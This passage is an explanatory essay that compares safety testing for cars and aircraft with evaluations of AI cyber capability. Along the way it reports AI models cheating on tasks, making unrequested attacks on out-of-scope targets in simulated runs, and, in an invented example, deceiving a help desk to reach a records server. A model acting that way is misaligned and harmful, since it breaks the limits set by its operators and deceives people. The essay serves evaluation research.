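| Functional | On a two-lane motorway, a slower car changes lanes into the gap in front of the automated car | analysts listing hazards |
| Logical | automated car's speed: 60 to 130 km/h; other car's speed: 40 to 130 km/h, and lower than the automated car's; gap: 5 to 100 metres; lane change: 2 to 8 seconds | engineers writing technical requirements |
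| Concrete | 110 km/h; 80 km/h; 30 metres; 3 seconds | testers with a simulator or a test track |

Engineers can add detail to the logical scenario, such as how often each value occurs in real traffic, or conditions that link values (for example, the other car must be slower). Nolte and colleagues point out that analysts can examine hazards before this, while the scenario is still described in words. ISO has since standardised the vocabulary and added a fourth level. CCAM Taxonomy's *Abstract scenario* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines that level as a formal description derived from the functional scenario.

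Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and each one needs pass/fail criteria before it counts as a test case, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). Menzel and colleagues add that ISO 26262 requires every test specification to have its own identifier and a reference to the item it verifies, so testers can trace a failed cut-in test to its requirement.

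Pass/fail criteria for a cut-in are hard to write because some cut-ins leave no driver enough room to avoid a crash. Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking, and then slows at a constant rate a. It avoids a collision if the gap is at least v·t + v²/2a. In the concrete scenario, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. If the car starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 8 m/s², it needs 4.2 + 4.3 = 8.5 metres, so it should pass with a gap of 30 metres. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need about 16.8 metres with the same braking. Whether a crash with a 12-metre gap counts as a failure depends on whether testers compare the car with that driver or with a faster one.

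Regulators have had to choose which situations an automated car must handle. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver remains ready to take over. In the text reprinted by Lexploria, a legal database, the rule on other cars cutting in applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For three kinds of motorway event, the regulation uses models of a human driver to separate crashes the car must avoid from crashes it can only make less severe.

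*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared the regulation's two models with two others. In the regulation's models, the driver either brakes fully or does nothing. The researchers designed one of the others, in which the driver also slows gently when trouble seems likely. Fewer crashes count as unavoidable under that model, so it sets a stricter standard for the car. The researchers found that it classified real traffic data best, and regulators included it in a proposal to amend the regulation.

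### Choosing which cases to run

The standard ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) covers the whole process for motorways. According to *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (METI, 2022), a Japanese ministry announcement, engineers set a safety target and then a range for each parameter. They pick out the critical scenarios within those ranges, run the tests and compare the results with the target. If the car falls short, they review it and start again.

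The logical cut-in contains infinitely many concrete cases, since cut-ins at 30 metres and 30.1 metres are different scenarios. Testers choose among them in three main ways.

Engineers can test values at regular steps across each range. With speeds in steps of 10 km/h, there are 44 pairs in which the other car is slower. Multiplying by 20 gaps (5, 10, 15 metres and so on) and 7 lane-change times gives 6,160 cases. A simulator can run that many, but halving every step would produce roughly sixteen times as many. The engineers would learn little from most of these runs, because the car would pass nearly all the cases with large gaps.

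Testers can also record thousands of real cut-ins and draw test cases from the recordings, so that common situations come up often and rare ones seldom. The share of failures then estimates how often the car would fail in real traffic, which a grid can't show. But if a dangerous combination occurs in one cut-in out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Testers can draw rare cases more often and give them less weight when they calculate the overall rate.

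Testers can also search for the boundary between passing and failing. Suppose the car passes with a gap of 100 metres and fails with a gap of 5. The testers try the midpoint, keep the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and repeat. After seven runs, they know the boundary to within a metre. This is efficient, but it assumes that a smaller gap is always harder. If the car's software loses track of vehicles at around 40 metres, there may be a second region of failure that the testers never try.

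Most teams would probably combine these methods. PEGASUS, for example, set out to build a database of relevant traffic scenarios, which Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues presented as a way to reduce the testing needed for sign-off.

### What coverage means, and where it fails

A carmaker that ran all 6,160 cases could truthfully claim to have covered the whole grid, but somebody chose the grid's ranges, steps and four parameters. The grid leaves out rain, motorcycles and a second car braking further ahead. Menzel and colleagues describe systematic ways of choosing representative values but acknowledge that these methods don't include a way to determine meaningful coverage. METI likewise listed the choice of test ranges, and having too much or too little data, among the problems that led Japan to propose the standard.

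METI also claims that the new approach derives scenarios "without omission", because it sorts dangers by whether they affect how the car recognises, judges or operates. Every danger may well fit one of these categories, but engineers still have to identify the dangers. ISO more cautiously aims for a representative set of tests that supports an argument for sufficient coverage. It also tells engineers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, as SOTIF requires, by varying known ones.

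Parameters also depend on each other. Menzel and colleagues give the example of lane width, which correlates with curve radius. In the cut-in, suppose 2 per cent of drivers leave a gap of under 10 metres and 2 per cent arrive at a closing speed above 50 km/h. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.04 per cent of cut-ins. If the same drivers do both, the figure is 2 per cent, fifty times as high. Testers who sample each parameter separately would therefore badly underestimate how common the most dangerous combination is, and would spend time on combinations that hardly ever occur.

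Most of the runs take place in simulators, which may be inaccurate. A simulated radar might return a clean signal where a real one would pick up reflections from a crash barrier, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal the error. Testers can repeat some of the cases on a test track and check whether the results agree. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems includes principles for judging whether virtual test tools are credible.

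### A criminal, an AI model and a small firm

AI evaluators face a similar open-ended situation when they have to build tasks from a one-sentence harm scenario. Here is a functional scenario in the same style: "A criminal without technical training uses a general-purpose AI model to take control of a small firm's network, starting from one office computer that is already infected."

For the logical scenario, evaluators replace the vague words with parameters. The values below are invented, and a real team would need to justify them.

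| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator skill (S) | states the goal and waits | restarts the model when it gets stuck | can follow technical instructions | has taken a few months of online courses |
| Tools (T) | chat only | the model can run commands | commands and standard security-testing software | several copies of the model sharing notes |
| Token budget (B) | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
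| Network size (N) | 5 computers | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Active defence (D) | none | alerts that someone reads the next morning | alerts that someone reads within an hour | a security team on duty day and night |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so the token budget limits how long it can work. A concrete scenario takes one value from each row, such as S2, T3, B3, N1, D2, and specifies one network in full detail, including its passwords. The evaluators add a success criterion, such as the model gaining control of the file server, and record which capability claim the test bears on.

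Writing scenarios this way exposes choices that would otherwise stay hidden. "Without technical training" could mean any of the four skill levels, and the evaluators' choice would change the result. A reviewer could also see at once that a team had tested only networks with no defence. Because the scenarios describe the criminal and the firm rather than a particular model, evaluators can reuse them for the next model. ISO makes the same point about scenarios for cars.

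### Sixteen settings instead of 1,024

Five parameters with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 settings. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators might want ten attempts at each setting, or 10,240 in all. Few teams could run that many long attacks.

They need far fewer settings if they require only that every pair of values from two different parameters occurs together at least once. The five parameters form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for 160 combinations in total. Each setting covers ten of them, so any design needs at least 16 settings. This table shows a design with exactly 16. Each cell is one setting, with skill given by the row and tools by the column.

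| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | B1 N1 D1 | B2 N2 D2 | B3 N3 D3 | B4 N4 D4 |
| **S2** | B2 N3 D4 | B1 N4 D3 | B4 N1 D2 | B3 N2 D1 |
| **S3** | B3 N4 D2 | B4 N3 D1 | B1 N2 D4 | B2 N1 D3 |
| **S4** | B4 N2 D3 | B3 N1 D4 | B2 N4 D1 | B1 N3 D2 |

Readers can check any pair in the table. For example, it pairs the largest budget with an undefended network once, in row S3, and the largest network with a round-the-clock security team once, in row S1. With ten attempts at each setting, the evaluators need 160 attempts instead of 10,240.

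This design suits faults that depend on two things at once, such as a program that crashes only with one printer and one language setting. It is weaker where three or more conditions have to coincide. Any three parameters have 64 combinations of values, and 16 settings can cover at most a quarter of them. A break-in might well need a capable operator, good tools and a large budget together. Evaluators would probably do better to use the 16 settings as a first survey and then test more thoroughly around the ones where the model came close to succeeding.

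### The AISI network as one concrete scenario

The best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. An attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

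This is one concrete scenario in the scheme above. The network has a fixed layout and no active defence (D1), the budget is 100 million tokens (B3), and the model works on its own after someone has given it the goal and network access, which is close to S1. The model uses the tools AISI supplied. Only the budget varies, since AISI plots the steps completed against the tokens spent. The curve for Mythos Preview is still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI expects a larger budget to produce better results.

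Ten attempts also leave the success rate at this one setting uncertain. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. There is other evidence of improvement, though. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

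Testing in a single setting can also be misleading. The second network, "Cooling Tower", is built around industrial control equipment, and Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office IT part of the network, although it was breaking through the same kind of system in "The Last Ones". AISI would have reported in April that no model could complete a network attack if it had built only "Cooling Tower", and that one could if it had built only "The Last Ones". The two networks AISI had in May are still a small sample of those that firms run.

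The most important untested parameter is defence. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A model can therefore keep making easily detected attempts until one works, whereas a security team might disconnect the infected computer after the first. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, but it isn't sure whether the model can attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for evaluations with active defenders.

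AISI's results also don't cover how the attacker gets in, since the test starts with access already gained, or whether a human could help when the model is stuck. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which is about using AI to find weaknesses in the government's own code, says more generally that results from artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. The criminal scenario has the same problem as the doubtful simulator, because real office networks contain forgotten machines and odd configurations that could make an attack easier or harder.

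### No traffic data, and an opponent who chooses

Carmakers can use recorded traffic to weight their scenarios, but exposure figures mean little for deliberate attacks, as the hospital scenario showed. Evaluators could survey small firms about their defences, but they would still lack good data on attackers, because records leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

The percentage of settings in which a model succeeds is therefore a poor measure of risk. If the model takes over the network in 2 of the 16 settings, more than one attack in eight could succeed, because criminals would seek out those two settings and could try again. If an attack works 3 times in 10 and attempts are independent, a criminal who attacks five similar firms has an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Evaluators should report which settings the model succeeded in and how easily a criminal could create them.

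The 16-setting design spreads its tests evenly and leaves out what is presumably the worst case for the firm, in which the most skilled operator has the best tools, the largest budget and no defence to overcome. A criminal would try to combine all of these advantages, but in the cell where S4 meets T4, the budget is the smallest of the four and the network has alerts.

Evaluators can fix this by adding S4, T4, B4, D1 by hand at all four network sizes, since a larger network might be either easier or harder to take over. The four added settings bring the total to 20 and could matter more than the other 16. If more skill, tools and tokens never hurt the attacker and more defence never helps it, then a model that can't succeed in these four can't succeed in any of the 1,024. That assumption needs checking, because an overconfident operator might interrupt a model that was about to succeed. Even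 repeated failure doesn't prove that the model can't succeed. If the model does succeed in one of the four, evaluators would still need the harder settings to learn how it performs against a defended firm.

The list of parameters can also be too short. RAND's researchers saw one AI model exploit the progress another model had made in breaking into a system, which saved it time and money. None of the five parameters describes whether someone else has already attacked the firm. Adding this as a sixth parameter with four values would raise the total to 4,096 settings, and 16 would no longer be enough to cover every pair of values.

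## Can coverage analysis reveal capabilities that nobody asked for?

Reading a trace table backwards exposes an unintended function only if the table includes it. The lift's odd service mode was found because somebody had written a test for it. If the programmer had added the mode and told nobody, the table would have contained no sign of it. Aviation engineers have a second way to search, starting from the program. They run the tests they wrote from the requirements, record which parts of the code ran, and ask what the rest is for.

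### A check on the tests

Engineers call this structural coverage analysis. Tests show whether the program meets its requirements, and the analysis shows how much of the code those tests reached. If they reached enough, the engineers write no more tests. Holloway stresses that the analysis is not a form of testing. He says anyone who speaks of "MC/DC testing" (MC/DC is the strictest grade of coverage) is either using the words very loosely or doesn't know the subject.

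The distinction affects what engineers do when they find a gap. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues explain that engineers first check that every requirement has tests, and only then look at the code. If some code never ran, they go back to the requirements to find out why. A new test written from the idle code would raise coverage to 100 per cent, but it would only check the code against itself. It also couldn't reveal a requirement the programmer forgot, because there would be no code for it. Code counts as exercised only if testers have run it and compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it.

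Tests written from requirements cannot show the absence of unintended functions, so DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, adopted structural coverage analysis as a technically feasible remedy.

### Three grades of coverage

A condition is a true-or-false statement that contains no "and", "or" or "not", such as "the pedal is pressed". A decision combines one or more conditions into a single true-or-false outcome. DO-178C requires no coverage at Level D and stricter coverage as the software level rises.

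| Grade | What the requirements-based tests must do | Required from |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | run every statement at least once | Level C |
| Decision coverage | also use every entry and exit point, and make every decision come out both true and false | Level B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself | Level A |

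NASA applies the strictest grade more widely. Its *SWE-219* requires 100 per cent MC/DC for every safety-critical software component, even in small projects, unless NASA's technical authorities approve an exception.

### Four tests out of eight

Suppose the braking software uses the expression "A and (B or C)" to decide whether to press the brakes. A means that the aircraft is on the ground, B that the pilot is pressing the pedal, and C that automatic braking is switched on. The three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four of them are enough for MC/DC.

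| Test | A: on the ground | B: pedal pressed | C: automatic braking on | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | on |
| FTF | false | true | false | off |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |
| TFT | true | false | true | on |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes, so changing A alone can change the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

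In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small here but grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues list two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne systems. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

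If the programmer forgets automatic braking and writes "A and B", TFT fails because the brakes stay off when they should come on. Decision coverage could miss this mistake, since it needs only TTF and FTF, and both would pass.

MC/DC can miss mistakes too. If the programmer leaves out the brackets, many programming languages will read the expression as "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the right answers and still show each condition changing the outcome by itself, so the engineers would report that every test passed with 100 per cent MC/DC. But the program would now apply the brakes whenever automatic braking is on, even in the air, which is the hazard that led to the requirement.

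The missing test is FFT, with the aircraft in the air and only automatic braking on. The engineers could have used it instead of FTF and still had a complete set of four, so whether they caught the mistake depended on a choice that the coverage figure doesn't record. A tester working from the requirement that the brakes stay off until touchdown would probably have tried FFT anyway.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite a 1999 industry survey in which over 75 per cent of respondents called the coverage requirement difficult and 74 per cent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests found important errors and did not cost much more than reaching a weaker grade of coverage.

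### What an idle piece of code can mean

NASA's *SWE-189* lists four reasons why tests might not reach a piece of code. Each calls for a different response. The examples are invented.

| Reason | Example in the braking software | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | code for disagreeing sensors has a requirement, but nobody tested it | write the test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | code releases the brakes when a wheel locks, which the aircraft needs but nobody wrote down | write the requirement, send it for safety review, then test it |
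| Dead code | a routine reads a sensor that the manufacturer no longer fits | remove it, or justify leaving it and make sure it cannot run |
| Deactivated code | brake settings are for a longer version of the aircraft | make sure they cannot switch on by accident in this version |

Dead code is the most contentious of these. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, advises removing it, while NASA accepts that a project may leave it in place. Removing it isn't always safer, because removing code late in a project can break something else.

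Idle code can also mean that the program is wrong. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is that A must be true and exactly one of B and C must be true. The programmer types B instead of A. Four tests written from the requirement all give the expected results, but coverage analysis shows that they haven't fully exercised the "exactly one" part of the code. The engineer returns to the requirement to write another test, perhaps with A and C true and B false, and finds that the program gives the wrong answer.

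Coverage analysis would easily reveal an unrecorded service mode in a lift, because the mode has its own lines of code, which do not run until somebody holds down the two buttons. It is much weaker when an unintended function uses only code that the tests have already run, as the expression without brackets does. The coverage figure also depends on what engineers count. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an estimate that tests covering every statement a programmer wrote might reach 75 per cent or less of the machine instructions generated from them.

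### Surplus functions that do no harm

Engineers can keep parts that nobody asked for unless those parts compromise the safety assessment. This rule is called innocuity, and it is one of the FAA's three "overarching properties". The other two, intent and correctness, concern the requirements and whether the product meets them. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, traces all three to a workshop in December 2015.

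According to Holloway, the rule doesn't simply forbid surplus parts because manufacturers often reuse components that do more than the new product needs, and because design work produces derived requirements that may introduce new hazards. The safety assessment has to cover the whole product, including the parts nobody requested.

A product can have one property without the others. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a small neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could not fully establish intent or correctness, because they couldn't show that the data were representative, but they did establish innocuity. This is plausible for a component that only reports on a battery, since assessors can ask what would happen if the report were wrong.

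Another of their cases is a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions, trained to imitate a table of manoeuvres that engineers had already validated. The assurance argument combined mathematical proof with safeguards that operate during flight. The engineers could also check the network against the table, since any departure from it was an error.

Developers of general-purpose models have neither a narrow output nor a validated table. To claim innocuity, they would first need a way to find the abilities they didn't ask for, and then they would have to show that none of them is dangerous. Holloway, who helped to develop the three properties, also says that nobody has yet conclusively shown them to be sufficient, even for aircraft.

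### Why running every weight says so little

A language model's code is a fairly short program that does arithmetic, and much the same lines run whether a user asks for a recipe or for ransomware. Models differ mainly in their weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Many models use every weight to process each word, so an evaluator who treated weights as lines of code would find none unused after a single word of input. Some models send each word through only part of the network, but each part still serves many purposes.

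A single test, such as the word "hello", would therefore give full coverage. The thirty simulated networks in the hospital example would not increase it.

In the braking program, each function has its own lines of code, so lines that never run during testing point to an untested function. A model has no such lines for breaking into a hospital. The same weights help to produce poems, recipes and attacks, and the result depends on how they combine for a particular input. Tests can therefore use every weight without showing everything the model can do.

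### Coverage by neuron

Researchers have tried counting activated neurons, which vary more from one input to the next. A neuron is a unit in a network that combines its inputs into one number, and it is activated when that number exceeds a chosen limit. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a counterpart of statement coverage.

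Neuron coverage looked promising at first. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. The remaining neurons were much like code that no test has run.

However, full neuron coverage is a weak condition. If one image activates all the neurons in a three-neuron network, coverage is 100 per cent, but the tester has seen only one of the eight possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. With 100 neurons there would be about 10³⁰ patterns. Other researchers devised stricter measures, which Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) compare in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, using a tool they built. Some of these measures divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach, and one adapts MC/DC.

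Several studies then questioned whether higher coverage helps testers find faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) examined adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network go wrong. These inputs appeared throughout the space that the coverage measures divide into sections, while natural inputs were sparse. According to the paper, earlier work succeeded because the researchers were searching for adversarial examples, and the high coverage probably hadn't helped.

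Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that raising coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects and had less natural-looking inputs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) attempted to replicate that result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. Yan and colleagues found that generating tests to raise coverage worked less well than using gradients, which show how a small change to the input affects the network's output.

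These experiments mostly used image classifiers. A classifier's task is fixed, so a fault is a wrong label, and researchers can count faults to see whether coverage predicts them. An unrequested ability doesn't produce a wrong label, so even a coverage measure that predicts faults might not help to find such an ability.

### Coverage for language models

*LeCov* (2024) adapted the approach to large language models. It adds measures for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, and for the model's uncertainty about its answers. One attention unit in Meta's LLaMA-7B outputs a list of 4,096 numbers. *LeCov* reduces each list to a single number, such as its mean or variance, divides the range of that number into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. This makes the calculation manageable, but the sections have no obvious connection with anything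 a user could do.

The broadest evaluation so far, *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied seven coverage measures to five language models from older families such as BERT and GPT-2, on four language tasks. The measures were fairly good at recognising varied test sets. Coverage reflected how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, model and task, and how many categories the inputs came from in 30 of 33.

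Coverage measures were poor at finding errors. Ren and colleagues found that inputs that caused a model to make errors raised coverage by just 0.32 per cent more than inputs with only harmless noise, which suggests that coverage rose because the inputs were new and not because they exposed a fault. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them (4.56 per cent more according to the paper's abstract, 3.35 per cent according to its introduction). They conclude that developers should weigh these small benefits against the computation that coverage requires for very large models.

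An evaluator could still use such a measure to notice when tasks are too similar. If fifty new hacking tasks barely changed the coverage, they might all be variations on one task. This would check the tests, as structural coverage does in aviation, but it would not reveal which other abilities the model has.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can measure coverage using patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, rather than by counting neurons. *RACC* (2026) does this for safety testing. It extracts patterns for safety-related concepts, then measures how many of them a set of prompts activates, separately and in combination. The measures are meant to ignore harmless prompts and give more weight to prompts that can trigger harmful behaviour.

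Measuring which concepts the tests cover is closer to a harm scenario than counting neurons, because the person who wrote the scenario can understand a concept such as "malicious software". But *RACC* is designed to test whether a model rejects harmful requests, so it provides evidence about what the model will do, not everything it can do. Its results also depend on the concepts extracted at the start. If none of them corresponds to a new kind of attack, the tests could cover every concept on the list without trying that attack.

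Finding an internal pattern would not prove an ability either. A model that reliably refuses to write ransomware must in some way recognise requests for it, so testers may find a strong pattern for ransomware in a model that writes it badly. Evaluators should therefore treat a pattern as a lead, which they can check by testing the model on a proxy task for the suspected ability.

### Comparing one version with the next

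Developers can also run the same large set of tasks on successive versions of a model and look for changes. Suppose an older model solves 180 of 400 varied tasks and a newer one solves 230. The net gain of 50 might consist of 62 tasks gained and 12 lost. Evaluators would check whether any of the 62 could help the people in a harm scenario or suggests a scenario that nobody has written. They would need several attempts per task, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

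Such comparisons can pick up large changes, as they did in 2026 with the first completion of AISI's "Cooling Tower" network and the unusual amount of cheating that METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheating is more relevant here because nobody had asked for it and METR had not designed its tasks to look for it.

Comparing model versions suits developers who release models often, because each comparison only has to explain the latest changes. But it can miss capabilities in two ways. If no task prompts either version to use a capability, the comparison shows no difference. And if the older model already had a dangerous ability that everyone missed, the newer one will appear unchanged. Engineers who modify an approved aircraft can start from a version whose functions have already been traced, but AI evaluators have no such starting point.

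### Exploring without a task list

Testers can explore a model without deciding beforehand what to look for. They can talk to it, give it tools and follow up anything odd, or have another model run thousands of such sessions and pass the strangest to a person. Using a model costs less and it can keep testing for longer, but it may miss the same things as the model it is testing, especially if the same company trained both. People who know a field well are more likely to recognise that an apparently dull answer would save an attacker a month of work.

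Evaluators can also find some unrequested capabilities in tests they already run, by recording everything the model does and not just whether it succeeds. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model reportedly completed unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score for the assigned task alone would not have shown this. The percentages describe one simulated set-up and don't predict how often a customer would see such behaviour, but they are ample reason to write a new harm scenario.

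The four explanations for idle code suggest how to deal with a surprising action. Suppose the model in the hospital example reaches the records server by persuading a simulated help desk to reset a password. If the harm scenario already includes deception, a test is missing, and the evaluators should write tasks that measure this skill directly. If it doesn't, the equivalent of a requirement is missing, and the person responsible for the scenarios needs to decide whether to add one. If the action depends on a tool that the released product won't include, it resembles deactivated code, and the developer has to make sure that users can't add the tool themselves. Removing dead code has no good equivalent, because developers can't locate an unwanted skill in the model and delete it. They can train the model further to suppress the skill, then test whether it comes back.

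Exploration also lacks a natural stopping point. Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as an exit criterion, which engineers use to decide when they have tested enough. An aviation team can stop once it has accounted for every line of code that its tests did not run. If a team exploring a model stops after a week without surprises, the testers may only have run out of ideas.

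## Can testing show that a system will not do something?

Many safety requirements specify what a system must not do. A lift's motor must not run with a door open, an airliner's brakes must not come on in the air, and a car's steering must not turn by itself. A claim that an AI model cannot succeed at some dangerous step (an inability claim) has the same form.

A single test can show that a system does something prohibited, but no finite number of tests can show that it never will. Suppose software must not apply an aircraft's brakes during approach. The software violates this requirement if the brakes come on in even one simulated approach. If they stay off in a thousand, a fault may still occur at a combination of speed, height and pedal position that none of those approaches included.

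A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold twenty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this reasoning fails for software, where a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. A program may handle the values 20 and 40 and fail at 31. Some faults also show up extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

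### How engineers rewrite a ban

Engineers often restate a prohibition as a positive requirement on an interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, "the motor must not run with a door open" becomes "the switch in the motor's power line closes only when the contacts on all eight door locks have closed". Testers can open each lock in turn, command the motor to run and check that the switch stays open.

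The interlock is useless if the motor can get power some other way, so engineers also separate the functions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the aim as keeping the critical parts small and protecting them from everything else. In the lift, the software that chooses floors and plays announcements would have no connection to the power switch, so even an unrecorded service mode could not start the motor with a door open.

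Analysis can show that the separation is real. An engineer uses the wiring diagram to list every path by which current could reach the motor, each of which needs the interlock. This covers cases that nobody would think to test, but only if the diagram matches the wiring.

For software, engineers can sometimes replace the wiring diagram with a mathematical proof. In the braking example, they might prove that, for every possible input, the pressure command is zero whenever the on-ground flag is off. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the product, not the product itself. The braking proof would not show that the landing-gear sensors report weight only on the ground.

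Engineers also inject faults to find out whether the protection works when something breaks. Carmakers, for example, feed a false steering command to a moving car. For the lift, a tester might jam one lock contact shut or cut a wire. Such a fault might not occur in ordinary running for years. But testers inject only the faults they have thought of.

These methods all require engineers to understand the system's design. Nobody can draw the paths by which a language model might reach a working attack, or state "cannot break into a hospital" precisely enough to prove it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for AI at present. Evaluators therefore rely much more on running tests and counting the results.

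### What a clean record is worth

Testing can't show that a system will never fail, but it can support an upper limit on the system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so after n trials without a failure, testers can reject any higher failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

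| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. After 30 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 10 per cent, which is much less reassuring than "no complications" sounds. If one complication does occur in n operations, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n.

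The rule becomes impractical at the reliability levels aviation requires. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

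Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar answer with Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who knows nothing else about a program and has watched it run for n hours without failing should see an even chance that it will run for another n. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of another billion.

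*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this kind of reasoning to automated cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the report, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95 per cent confidence that they match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

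These calculations treat the test record as the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that engineers take many precautions when developing a car, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to their existing confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation, if engineers are 95 per cent confident from examining a design that it contains no faults, n hours of testing without failure justify expecting about 10n more. A fleet might need to fly 100,000 hours safely in its first year, which would require only 10,000 hours of testing. That year's flights then provide evidence for the next year, as long as nothing important changes.

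This argument depends on the prior confidence being justified. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of confidence that comes only from a good development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could claim a 6/7 chance, or about 86 per cent, that the sixth will cause none. Even that figure assumes the sixth model is like the others, but developers usually build each new model to be more capable.

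Testing takes less time for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually need longer per test. Still, the shorter testing time is another reason to rely on a simple interlock for safety.

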